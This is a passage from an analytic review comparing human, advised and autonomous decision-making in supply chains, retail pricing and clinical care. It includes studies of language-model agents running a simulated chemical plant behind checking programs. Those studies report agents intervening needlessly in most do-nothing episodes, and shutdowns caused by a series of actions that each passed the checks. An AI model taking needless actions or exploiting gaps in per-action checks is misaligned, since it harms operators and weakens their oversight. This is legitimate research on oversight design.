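| Qwen-3 4B after training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The trained model's worst run cost less than the untrained model's average. The paper lists only six usable results from student teams for 25 weeks, which are too few to add much, and two of those teams account for most of the total cost. The six results average $6,239, although the paper gives the students' average as $6,739.

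Training worked only when the four roles learned together. When each role trained its own model on its own costs, extreme orders persisted and the chain did worse than with the untrained model. The most successful shared training also rewarded each agent for its own costs, so the difference probably came from pooling the roles' experience. Pooling experience would be difficult in a real supply chain because the stages usually belong to separate companies that don't share their costs, though a single company could still set a budget.

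Another possible remedy is exception review (AE), in which a person reviews only unusually large orders. A buyer might not improve an agent's ordinary orders but would probably question one for ten times the usual amount. Exception review would be easy to add to this experiment.

### Other inventory tests

Language models look less capable as inventory managers in independent tests. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had an agent play only the retailer for 25 weeks, while the other three roles followed fixed equations that the agent didn't know. The study compared nine ways of organising the agent's work, such as having it criticise its own answer or having several copies discuss each order.

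Total costs ranged from 19,400 to 56,100 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 30,900 to 54,700 with GPT-4.1. Discussion between copies produced the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1, so a company that tuned its agents around one model might have to retune them from scratch after switching to another. These costs are not comparable with the earlier ones because the simulated chain is different. The comparison is also only between versions of A, with no H or HA arm.

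*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in five inventory settings, some with random delivery times. Most models had biases similar to people's, such as ordering too close to average demand. GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model largely avoided these biases when ordering for one selling period at a time, but did poorly at limiting the bullwhip effect. These models are older than GPT-5 mini, so newer ones may do better. If software makes the same mistakes as people, though, letting it act alone will gain little, as happened when Sterman automated his players' own rules.

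### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that engineers have used since the 1990s to compare control methods. It has 41 measurements and 12 controls and becomes unstable if nothing regulates it. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) used it to test language models that work through a problem before answering.

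Conventional controllers adjusted the plant every 36 seconds. The language model worked above them, responding to alarms and otherwise checking the plant every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour episode. Each time, it could make one move:

- change one of nine targets within set limits
- switch on one of two protective control schemes that engineers had prepared
- run one of four approved procedures, such as cutting production by 25%
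- do nothing, or shut the plant down in an orderly way

The model could not move a valve directly. A checking program compared each proposal with fixed limits. For new targets and protective schemes, the program also simulated the next six hours and rejected any proposal that would, for example, cause an emergency shutdown that doing nothing would avoid. The model could revise a rejected proposal once.

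There were 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. In five, the right response was to do nothing. In another five, a disturbance always caused an emergency shutdown unless something intervened. The last three changed the required product grade by more than the basic controllers could manage.

| Control | Episodes within safety limits, out of 39 | Proposals rejected by fixed limits |
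|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 24 | |
| Basic controllers with both protective schemes on | 39 | |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 27 |

Alhazmi had adjusted the scenarios beforehand so that basic control failed in all 15 of the dangerous episodes and the protective schemes succeeded. The figure of 24 out of 39 therefore results from the design and doesn't measure how often real controllers fail. Basic control also differs from H, because a staffed control room would have someone to answer the alarms. The experiment compares A with conventional automation and has no human arm.

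Much of the success may be due to the prepared actions. A fixed list of alarm responses, such as cutting production when pressure became critical, also kept the plant within its limits in the dangerous episodes. The difference was in diagnosis, where Sonnet-5 at high effort identified the cause in all 15 episodes and the list did so in two. However, an episode counted as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right, and its final diagnoses were less accurate.

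The checks made no difference to the best model's success rate. Alhazmi removed first the simulation and then all the checks, and Sonnet-5 at high effort still succeeded in 39 of 39 episodes. With the checks on, the simulation had never rejected any of the model's proposals, and the fixed limits had rejected three, all for values at or just beyond a limit. The test was too mild to show how much the checks would protect against a seriously wrong action.

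Three of the 156 episodes with a language model in charge ended in an emergency shutdown. In one, Sonnet-5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve when the problem was the reactant mixture. In another, GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and drained a vessel. In the third, GLM-5.2 started with the right diagnosis but later changed to a wrong one. In each case, the checks had approved every action the model carried out. The checks examined each action separately over six hours, but the harm built up over a longer period through a series of actions, as can happen when settings are coupled and results arrive late.

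The language models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes in which they should have done nothing, though only GLM-5.2 did serious harm, in one episode. The models could also keep the plant safe by reducing production. In the dangerous episodes, Sonnet-5 at high effort ran the reactant feed about 19% lower than the protective schemes did. The main success measure doesn't count this lost production.

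These episodes moved slowly enough that there is little reason to exclude a person. Sonnet-5 at high effort averaged 2.5 actions per 48-hour episode. In one scenario the first alarm came after 2.9 hours and the plant would have shut down after about six, so an operator would have had roughly three hours to review the first recommendation. Alhazmi allowed only three minutes between each decision and its execution, and didn't test a longer wait. If a 20-minute wait made no difference, the same software could probably achieve most of the same benefit as an advisory system, unless operators rejected good recommendations or accepted only part of a sequence.

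In the hardest scenario, Sonnet-5 at high effort switched on the scheme that corrects the reactant mixture and cut production in stages because the scheme would temporarily disturb the liquid levels. An operator who accepted only the first action, objecting to the lost output, might have caused the overflow that the production cuts were meant to prevent.

### Checking proposals before they run

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, focused on the checks themselves. Their simulated plant makes acetone, and has spare pumps, 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety interlocks that the language model can't override. They tested four language models in 20 scenarios with one or more faults, using five ways of judging a proposed action:

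- no check, except that the plant could execute the command
- a language model acting as judge
- a trial run in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant
- fixed rules about the evidence for an action, the agent's authority and the plant's procedures
- the same rules plus a projection of the action's consequences

If nobody intervened, 18 of the 20 scenarios stopped the plant, at a cost of $399,000 under the researchers' assumed prices. With checks in place, three of the language models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) reduced this to five to eight stops and recovered $209,000 to $265,000, or 52% to 66% of the loss. In four scenarios the condenser lost its cooling, and the researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant running. Five stops may therefore be close to the best result these actions allow.

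The kind of check mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which had 13 stops without a check, 7 with fixed rules and 15 with a language model as judge. An organisation that uses a weak model to propose actions shouldn't assume another language model will catch its mistakes. Alhazmi's result without checks is consistent with this, because a check makes little difference when the model rarely proposes a bad action.

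As in the Tennessee Eastman tests, no operator took part. The financial gain is measured against a plant in which nobody responds to a fault, so it would be smaller in a staffed plant. The experiment can't show whether a person would judge proposals better than the fixed rules, although that comparison would be a useful way to study exception review.

### What the simulators leave out

Simulators tend to favour autonomous systems because they leave out much of what a person could contribute. An operator's private information is present in a simulator only if someone has programmed it in. The autonomous system can also lack information that is available in principle. Alhazmi found that Sonnet-5 did not respond to one required change of product grade in all three runs, leaving the product 13.6 percentage points from its target. It corrected the problem once its summary of the plant included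 the size of the gap. In a real plant, someone would first have to notice that the summary was incomplete.

The simulations also omit some or all of the effects of faulty sensors. Alhazmi included no faulty sensors. Vyas and Mercangöz included a pressure sensor that read 1.2 bar too low, but their safety interlocks used the true pressure, as did those in the Tennessee Eastman tests. A real safety system has to rely on instruments, which can be faulty too.

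The plant may also behave in ways that the software's own simulation doesn't predict. Vyas and Mercangöz didn't test this, because their digital twin matched the plant exactly. Alhazmi's checking program wasn't given the true disturbance, and it sometimes predicted that an action was safe when that action later contributed to a shutdown. His dangerous scenarios all had a prepared remedy, so they don't show what a language model would do about a fault that no engineer had anticipated. Vyas and Mercangöz also stopped the simulated clock while the language model was deciding, which removed the delay that matters most in a fast emergency.

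Supply-chain games leave out suppliers who respond strategically. A real supplier facing erratic orders might ration its goods, raise its prices or prioritize a steadier customer. An agent trained against copies of itself does not encounter such responses in training.

Setting the budget in the beer game also required knowing demand, because Long and colleagues set it at twice the total that customers would order. If demand rises from 4 to 8 cases a week in week 5, customers order 184 cases over 25 weeks, so the budget would be 368, assuming each case uses one unit. If demand rose to 24 instead, an agent that simply ordered what its customers bought would run out of budget in week 19. The budget that prevents panic ordering would then also block justified orders, unless someone noticed in time to raise it.

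## Field experiments in which managers can override the algorithm

Simulators rarely include what managers hear from suppliers or know about local customers. Retailers can measure the value of this private information because many already let managers override software that recommends stock, orders or prices. If a retailer applies the overrides in some stores and ignores them in others, the difference in profit shows whether the overrides helped.

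### Which car parts to keep

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, conducted at an American chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's software used sales history, local car registrations and the weather to forecast demand for each part at each store, and recommended dropping parts that weren't worth their shelf space. The chain's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts on sale.

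George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the trial, which lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The chain followed its buyers' overrides in some stores, but in others, chosen at random, it ignored them and did what the software recommended. The trial therefore compared buyers using the software (HA) with the software alone (A), which few field experiments do. It had no arm in which buyers worked alone (H), so nobody can calculate what share of the possible gain the advice captured.

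Stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts in their growth stage, which were still fairly new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range.

The likely reason is that the software had a long sales record for a mature part and almost none for a new one. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer gets parts from the manufacturer's suppliers. An independent retailer sees few of those early sales, but the suppliers see them. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers constantly exchanged such information.

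A made-up example shows how this could produce the split. Suppose a buyer's estimate of a part's yearly sales at a store is typically off by 1.5 units, whether the part is old or new. The software is typically off by 0.5 units for an old part and 3 for a new one. If their errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error. For the old part, the weights are 1/0.5² = 4 for the software and 1/1.5² = 0.44 for the buyer, so the buyer's estimate should count for 10%. For the new part, the software's weight falls to 1/3² = 0.11 while the buyer's stays at 0.44, so the buyer's estimate should count for 80%.

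An override gives the buyer's estimate a weight of 100% in both cases. That halves the error for the new part but triples it for the old one. Even the best weighting of the two estimates would reduce the software's error by only 5% for the old part, compared with 55% for the new one.

The chain could keep overrides for growth-stage parts and carry out the other recommendations automatically. If growth-stage parts would earn a tenth of profits under the software alone, the published figures would imply that overrides reduce profits on the other parts by about 9%, and that the selective rule would earn 2.3% more than the software alone. The university's article suggests dividing the work differently, with buyers choosing which products the chain carries and software deciding which stores get them.

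The lack of data on new parts explains the good overrides better than the bad ones. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses a large retailer's records, also finds that overrides can improve forecasts when data are scarce or conditions are uncertain. It adds that overrides can do harm when managers face pressure from stakeholders or have the wrong incentives. A supplier who shares early sales figures also wants its parts to stay on the shelf, so the same conversations could lead to both good and bad overrides.

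The managers may also have had little attention to give each decision. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a car-parts retailer, possibly the same one, that sells nearly half a million parts, of which an average store can stock about 25,000. A handful of managers could override the software's choices for thousands of stores, so they can't have known most of those choices in detail.

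### Ordering advice in convenience stores

*Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) tested much simpler software, which forecast demand from a moving average of past sales. A chain in mainland China introduced it in some stores and left the others unchanged, so the study compares HA with H. The abstract doesn't describe the choice of stores as random. According to *Digitally-assisted empowerment* (Chong), about 20 stores used the system for more than six months in 2019. Each store sold roughly 1,000 different items, and its manager had the final say on every order.

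Service levels, a measure of how reliably a store can meet demand from its stock, improved by 2.9% without extra inventory or reduced revenue. The larger benefit was the time managers saved. Daily ordering took them 36.5% less time, down from 72 minutes to around 45. Most managers began placing orders from home or while commuting.

Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended because they expected demand to rise. They tended to postpone recommended orders for slow-moving items because they worried about excess stock.

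A moving average reacts late to changes in sales. If an item has sold 10 units a day and sales jump to 20, a seven-day average is only 12.9 after two days and takes a week to reach 20. A manager who sees a heatwave coming, or hears that a nearby office is planning an event, can order earlier. Managers' private information is therefore more useful when the software is basic, and Li and colleagues conclude that a small retailer can do well with a cheap algorithm if managers can correct it.

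Some overrides reflect costs that the software leaves out. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied orders for 19,417 combinations of item and store at a supermarket chain. Store managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. This would be a mistake if the cost of stock were all that mattered, but managers also have to find staff to unpack deliveries. The researchers used the pattern of overrides to design a better ordering system. They could not have done so if the software had placed every order itself.

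### One experiment or two

An abstract for an earlier talk, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, describes a field experiment in which managers could override the system's order recommendations, although the title suggests automatic ordering. Managers postponed recommended orders, placed orders when the system recommended none, and increased order quantities.

This is probably the same experiment as the one in convenience stores. Both accounts describe the same kinds of overrides, and Xu's curriculum vitae lists several talks between 2023 and 2025 on "Auto-Replenishment with Human Oversight" but only one paper on replenishment, with Li and Wang. Neither account describes orders going out without a manager's approval, so the two accounts are best treated as one comparison of HA with H, which can't show what automatic ordering would have added.

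In interpreting the overrides, the published paper emphasises managers' useful knowledge, whereas the talk describes a "compliance trap". Managers overrode the algorithm most when it was accurate and following it would have helped most, and they followed it more when it was inaccurate and their own judgement was most valuable. The abstract suggests that people turn to the software when demand is hard to forecast and trust themselves when the task looks easy.

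If that is right, average adherence is a poor measure of the value of advice. Suppose a store places 50 orders for steady items and 50 for erratic ones. Compared with the manager's own choice, following the software gains 10 per order for steady items and loses 4 per order for erratic ones. Managers in the trap might follow 50% of the recommendations for steady items and 90% for erratic ones, for a total gain of 70. If they reversed those percentages, average adherence would still be 70%, but the gain would be 350. Automatic ordering would gain 300, so advice with the same average adherence could do much worse than automatic ordering or somewhat better.

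### Clearance prices at Zara

At the end of each season, the Spanish clothing chain Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks. One manager for each country sets the discounts, usually every week. Managers used to follow a rule of thumb, cutting a price if the stock would outlast the sale at the current rate of purchases. In 2008 Zara tested software that instead recommended the prices likely to earn the most revenue over the whole sale, even if some clothes remained unsold. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) report in *Believing in Analytics* that this advice raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a pilot in two countries.

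Zara then introduced the system gradually in other countries. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations. In the winter 2010 sale, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores adopted 61.0% of the recommended prices, and managers of franchises adopted 46.4%. When managers overrode the system, they usually chose a lower price. The median weekly discount was zero in the system's recommendations and about 20% in the managers' decisions.

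Managers were still using their old rule. Each additional week that the stock would last raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point in both groups. Managers could see the stock figures, which the system's screen displayed prominently, but not the revenue at the end of the season.

The number of decisions also affected how often managers overrode the software. Managers had hundreds of prices to set each week, and in countries with Zara's own stores, each additional price category within a product group raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points. These managers may have been merging categories to reduce their work, as the old practice encouraged. Among franchise managers, each additional category lowered the chance by 1.5 points. Limited attention can therefore make people either fall back on a familiar rule or approve whatever the software recommends.

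Zara's pricing rules linked these decisions and made some irreversible. A price could not rise during the sale, and product groups that reached the same price had to share it until the end. If a manager cut €19.95 tops to €14.95 in the second week, they merged with the tops already at that price, and the software could no longer recommend different prices for the two groups. A manager who did this and then followed every later recommendation would have high adherence, even though one early override had removed better options for the rest of the sale.

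The Zara pilot compared pricing by managers who had the software's advice (HA) with pricing by managers alone (H). Zara's experience shows that managers won't necessarily keep following advice that worked well at first. No country let the software set prices alone, so the results don't show how much revenue automatic pricing would have earned.

### Ways of raising adherence

Zara changed the system's screen twice to draw attention to revenue. From summer 2011, the screen showed the revenue earned so far as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. Adherence did not change significantly. From summer 2012, managers could also see their own figure for the same product group and week of the previous year. Adherence among franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own stores, and the two groups ended up at similar levels.

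The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because Zara changed the screen for everyone at once. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the own-store countries as a control group, although managers there had helped improve the screen and saw the same changes. They also report that adherence rose by 15.3 points among the least adherent quarter of franchise managers and fell by 4.7 points among the most adherent quarter. Some of that pattern would probably have appeared anyway, since unusually high and low scores tend to move back towards the average.

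Revenue also improved between the 2010 and 2013 winter sales, but the change in adherence may not have caused it. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) notes that managers who overrode the system more often earned less revenue. This could mean that the overrides reduced revenue, or that managers whose stock was selling badly overrode the system more often.

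Asking people for their own forecasts may also help. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) ran a field experiment with a drinks vending machine company, where an algorithm recommended which products each machine should stock. Workers were generally reluctant to follow it, but became more willing when it included their forecasts. The forecasts might give the software information that only the workers have, and might also make the recommendation feel partly their own. The experiment compared two versions of HA, so it doesn't measure the difference between HA and A.

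Workers avoided using the advice on the busiest machines and preferred to use it on machines with volatile sales. A better selection of drinks would presumably bring in the most money at busy machines, so the company may have gained less than workers' average adherence suggested. The preference for volatile machines, where demand was harder to predict, also resembles the compliance trap.

Explaining the algorithm more clearly is a less certain remedy. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (2022) argues that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex processes. It suggests that an organisation should involve respected colleagues in developing and testing the algorithm, which might persuade others to accept even recommendations they can't interpret. Zara's successful change gave managers a familiar number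 by which to judge the results, without explaining the algorithm.

Managers who can override an algorithm sometimes follow it closely. In 2023 the system in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) recommended how much of each medicine to send to health facilities in Sierra Leone, and district pharmaceutical managers could override it. On a normalised scale, the average difference between recommended and actual quantities ranged from 0.109 in the least compliant of the five districts to 0.000 in the most compliant. In the most compliant district, human approval evidently changed almost nothing, so an autonomous system would have made almost the same allocations.

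When managers follow most but not all of an algorithm's advice, researchers can estimate the effect of following it by dividing the effect of offering it by the resulting increase in adherence. For example, if offering advice improved supply by 8 points and raised adherence from zero to 80%, the effect of following it would be 8/0.8 = 10 points. The medicine study includes such an estimate. This estimate would match the gain from letting the algorithm act autonomously only if the rejected recommendations were as good as the accepted ones, but managers with useful private information will reject the worse ones.

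### Filtering overrides at Zalando

Higher adherence helps only if the overrides it removes are bad, so a company might do better to filter overrides. The online fashion retailer Zalando could test this because its software already set prices by default. Every week, the software chose a discount for each product in each country, within limits such as a maximum weekly change. Category managers, each responsible for one type of clothing, could override it with a larger discount. This arrangement resembles exception review (AE), but people rather than software picked the exceptions.

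Managers overrode about 7% of daily prices. The products with overridden prices earned about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profits, so they made less than half as much profit per euro of sales as the rest. This alone doesn't show that the overrides were bad, since managers may have picked products that were already selling poorly.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked managers' overrides of the software's prices at random in two experiments, reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. Before the first, they used the company's forecasts to predict the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the software's. To limit the business risk, they included only the half of overrides with the worst predicted effect on margin. The sample had about 32,900 products in 12 countries, and managers didn't know about the experiment. The researchers assigned similar products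 as a group, because a higher price for one pair of boots may send customers to another.

Over 15 days, blocking these overrides raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit with the overrides was small. In one half of the sample, the products would have lost money on average with the overrides in place.

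The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Among the products that managers had wanted to discount, blocking overrides raised prices by about 14% and reduced revenue by 38%, but had no significant effect on average profit.

That average covers both good and bad overrides. Blocking the half of overrides predicted to be better reduced profits. Blocking the other half seemed to raise profits, but the increase was not statistically significant. The two effects differed by about 43 percentage points. Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando could use the same prediction to block only the bad overrides. They inferred the benefit of such a filter from the two halves and did not test it as a separate arm.

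The software's own forecasts could identify good overrides, which is surprising because those forecasts by definition lack managers' private information. One explanation is that guardrails sometimes kept the software from choosing the price its forecast favoured by limiting large changes, whereas managers could go beyond the limit. Some good overrides may therefore have relied on information that the software also had but could not fully act on. Looser guardrails would capture part of that gain without a manager, but they would also allow larger mistakes when the forecast was wrong.

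The bad overrides have a simpler explanation. Managers set the same discount for a product in every country, although demand differed between countries and the software could set a separate price for each. A second group of managers approved or rejected the overrides in batches that could contain thousands of products, and checked only whether the overall discount suited the country's targets. Such a review can stop excessive spending on discounts but can't identify a poor discount on a particular product.

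### Prices for a metals seller

Advice produced a larger gain in a business where each price depends on a conversation. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with an American company that cuts aluminium and steel to order for industrial customers. Its salespeople set a price for every request and could consider, for example, whether a customer on the phone sounded desperate for the metal.

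For each salesperson, the researchers built a statistical model of that person's past prices from facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the customer's identity. The model then recommended what the salesperson would normally charge, rather than trying to calculate the best price. Its only advantages were that it was consistent and unaffected by moods, such as the urge to make up for a bad morning.

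Over eight business days, the company compared HA with H by randomly assigning more than 2,000 requests for quotes to receive a price recommendation or not. Salespeople could accept the recommended price, adjust their own or ignore the advice. With recommendations, profit per item was $10.95 (11%) higher, and the salespeople's prices moved closer to the model's.

The company wouldn't risk letting the model set prices alone, so the researchers estimated how customers would have responded and simulated the alternatives. They calculated that pricing every quote automatically would earn 4.9% more than the salespeople's own prices. Sterman's beer-game players would have saved a similar amount, 5%, if a computer had applied their own ordering rules consistently.

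Advice produced a gain of 11% in a short trial, while automation produced a gain of 4.9% in a simulation based on a model of demand. Because the figures come from different methods, their ratio isn't a reliable estimate. Still, advice may plausibly gain more than automation in this business, because a salesperson who sees the usual price can correct an impulsive quote and still charge more for an urgent order, whereas the model alone has no information about urgency.

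The researchers also simulated exception review, but did not use it to set prices for customers. A second program used features of the order and the customer to predict whether the salesperson or the model would earn more, and assigned each quote accordingly. It sent salespeople more of the complex quotes, such as those with many items or metal that needed processing. Expected profit was 7.8% higher than with salespeople alone, compared with 4.9% higher for full automation.

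Zalando's filter and the metals seller's program are both meant to identify the cases where a person improves on the algorithm. Zalando's filter only assesses overrides that managers have already proposed, so managers still have to find the products to reprice. The metals seller's program chooses between a person and the model before anyone sets a price. This saves more time, but the program has to infer from an order's recorded features whether a person may have information the software lacks. For example, it would send a simple order to the model even if the customer had said on the phone that it was urgent.

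### How long the results took

These trials differ greatly in how soon the result of a decision is known. The table orders five of them by this delay, estimated from how each business works.

| Setting | Arrangements compared | Length of trial | Wait for the result of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts | HA and A | 12 months | About a year for a typical part |
| Zara's clearance prices (pilot) | HA and H | One sale | Weekly for sales, 10 to 12 weeks for total revenue |
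| Zalando's discounts | Software with human overrides, and A | 13 to 15 days | Days for sales, the rest of the season for unsold stock |
| Convenience stores | HA and H | Over six months | Probably days |
| Metal prices | HA and H | 8 business days | Until the customer accepts or refuses |

Only the car-parts trial both compared advice with automatic execution and ran long enough to measure slow results. The buyers did worse overall than the software. This doesn't show that the delay was the cause, because the same buyers did better than the software with new parts, where results were presumably no quicker. No trial in this group varied the delay within the same business.

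Review delay hardly matters in any of these businesses, so the trials test how good people's overrides are and provide almost no evidence about fast operations.

A short trial can also mislead when some of the stock sells after the trial ends. Suppose Zalando has ten coats that cost it 50 each. At a manager's price of 55, it sells all ten within two weeks and makes a profit of 50. At the software's price of 70, it sells four and makes 80, so a two-week trial favours the software. If Zalando later sells the remaining six for 40 each, it loses 60 on them and its total profit falls to 20. If it sells them for 60 each, its total profit rises to 140. Blocking overrides cut sales by 39% in the second Zalando experiment, which lasted 13 days, so the result over a full season could be better or worse.

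Slow sales also make it hard for buyers to learn from their overrides. If a car part sells once a year on average at a store, and sales occur independently, the chance of no sales in a given year is 37%. For a part that sells once every two years, the chance is 61%. A year without a sale in one store is therefore weak evidence about whether the buyer was right to keep the part. Across 100 stores, the first part would sell about 100 units a year and the second about 50, and random variation would rarely obscure that difference. A part removed from every store produces no sales data. If a retailer keeps flagged parts in some stores and removes them from others, its buyers can get evidence that they could never get from their own decisions.

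## Clinical trials of dosing advice and automatic treatment

In medicine, evidence that a decision was right can take from under a minute to several months to arrive, depending on the treatment, while a car-parts buyer may wait a year. Researchers can also assign patients to treatments at random, much as the car-parts chain did with its stores. The operator in these trials is a clinician or, with insulin, often the patient.

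Ventilators and anaesthetic drugs take effect in seconds or minutes, insulin in hours, and drugs for anaemia in months. In the trials, software controls ventilators and anaesthetics on its own, only gives advice on anaemia drugs, and does either with insulin. Comparing treatments therefore can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of autonomy. Many of the trials also measure how well a reading such as blood glucose was controlled, and a steadier reading doesn't always make a patient healthier.

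### Ventilators

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. Staff choose the size and number of breaths, the concentration of oxygen and the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths. These settings depend on one another. Large breaths can injure the lungs, but a patient who gets smaller breaths needs more of them to clear the same amount of carbon dioxide. Clinicians usually adjust oxygen only at intervals, according to the website Critical Care Reviews, so a patient's oxygen level can drift out of the prescribed range between checks.

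A closed-loop system uses the measured effect of its last action to choose the next one. INTELLiVENT-ASV is a closed-loop ventilator mode in which clinicians choose target ranges for oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the exhaled air. *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation* reports that the ventilator then adjusts the settings breath by breath. At 22 breaths a minute, a patient takes more than 30,000 breaths a day, so nobody could approve each adjustment.

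*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige et al., 2026) compared this mode (A) with ventilation by staff (H) in 1,201 adults at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Each patient's score was the number of days, out of the first 28, spent alive and off the ventilator, or zero if the patient died. The median was 16.7 days with automatic ventilation and 16.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths within 28 days were also similar, at 37.2% and 36.5%.

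The automatic mode seemed to control breathing better. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical appraisal of the trial, reports that 26.9% of patients on automatic ventilation and 45.0% of the others were in a range the researchers had defined as critical. But the researchers had enough data to judge this for only 13% of patients. Severe lack of oxygen was also less common with automatic ventilation (16.0% against 21.1%), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

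Better control may have made no difference to the main outcome because the comparison group already received excellent care. Staff followed strict limits on breath size and pressure, and checked at least three times a day whether each patient was ready for less support. In addition, many patients needed a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest or a brain injury, which finer ventilator settings can do little to treat.

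A clinician also decided when to remove the breathing tube in both groups. If the software detects at midnight that a patient can breathe alone, but staff do not assess the patient until 8 a.m., the patient spends another eight hours on the ventilator. An autonomous system can therefore still have a review delay if people make the decision to end treatment.

Earlier trials were more favourable. Rose, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, pooled 62 trials with 5,052 participants, nearly all adults. Automatic systems shortened ventilation by 24% (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%) and intensive care stays by 14%, and fewer patients needed the breathing tube put back. There was no detectable difference in deaths.

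These trials averaged about 80 participants, and their results for the length of ventilation varied widely. Some compared automatic systems with ordinary care without a fixed protocol. Rose and colleagues searched for trials up to February 2024, so their estimate doesn't include the much larger trial by Sinnige and colleagues. A hospital where staff check patients irregularly might still gain from automation, but one with routines as strict as those in the larger trial would probably save little more than staff time.

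### Anaesthesia

General anaesthesia combines drugs for unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation, and the effect of changing an infusion usually shows within minutes. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* reports a randomised trial in which software controlled all three drugs for one group of surgical patients, while staff adjusted them by hand for the other. All three effects were adequate 87% of the time under software control and 65% under manual control.

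In the same trial, 90% of patients in the automatic group and all patients in the manual group had an adverse event. With rates this high, the count must include many minor events, so the difference is weak evidence about serious harm.

The difference was smaller in *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index-guided closed-loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a trial with 119 children. Software that controlled one drug kept children at the target depth of anaesthesia for 80% of the time, compared with 74% under manual control. The median share of time when anaesthesia was too light was 5% with the software and 10% with manual control.

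Both systems controlled anaesthesia using the bispectral index, a number that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity, and the researchers used the same index to judge the results. If the monitor reads five points too high in one patient, the software will hold the reading at 50 while the true value is 45, and the researchers will count this as perfect control. An anaesthetist may deepen anaesthesia on purpose before a painful step, and the researchers will count that as an error if the index leaves its range. Software has an advantage on any measure it was built to control, so these trials are good evidence of steadier readings but weak evidence of better recovery.

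### Why insulin is hard to dose

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. They have to inject it or wear a pump that delivers it under the skin. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over years, while too much can cause confusion or unconsciousness within hours.

Insulin from a healthy pancreas goes straight into the bloodstream, but injected insulin must first be absorbed from the tissue under the skin. Fast-acting types start to work after about 15 minutes, have their strongest effect after an hour or two, and continue for several more hours. A meal can raise glucose faster than the insulin acts. Wearable sensors add a further delay of a few minutes because they measure glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind the level in the blood.

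In a made-up example, a person has a glucose level of 220 mg/dl and wants 120. Each unit of insulin eventually lowers the level by 50, so the person takes the right dose, two units. An hour later only 30% of the effect has arrived, and the level is 190. If the person looks only at that reading, they will take another 1.4 units, and the level will end up at 50, which is dangerously low. If they subtract the insulin that hasn't acted yet, they will take no more.

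The beer game's players made the same mistake when they ignored goods on order. Unlike surplus stock, which a buyer can sell later, insulin cannot be removed from the body. A pump can still stop delivering the background insulin that it normally provides all day, and the person can eat sugar.

### Trials of insulin advice

The most favourable comparison for advice comes from Nimri and colleagues' *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (2020). They assigned 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes and a pump to receive advice on their insulin doses every three weeks for six months, from either software or physicians at specialist academic centres. The software could advise on meal doses, corrections and background insulin, or on habits such as the timing of doses, according to Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes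 insulin use for youths* (2020).

Glucose was within the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dl 50.2% of the time with the software and 51.6% with the physicians. Dangerously low readings, below 54 mg/dl, made up 1.3% with the software and 1.0% with the physicians. The trial was designed to test whether the software's results were worse than the physicians' by more than a margin set in advance (a non-inferiority test), and on both measures they were not. The physicians' group had three severe events (two of very low glucose and one of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids) and the software's group had none, but three events are too few to compare the groups.

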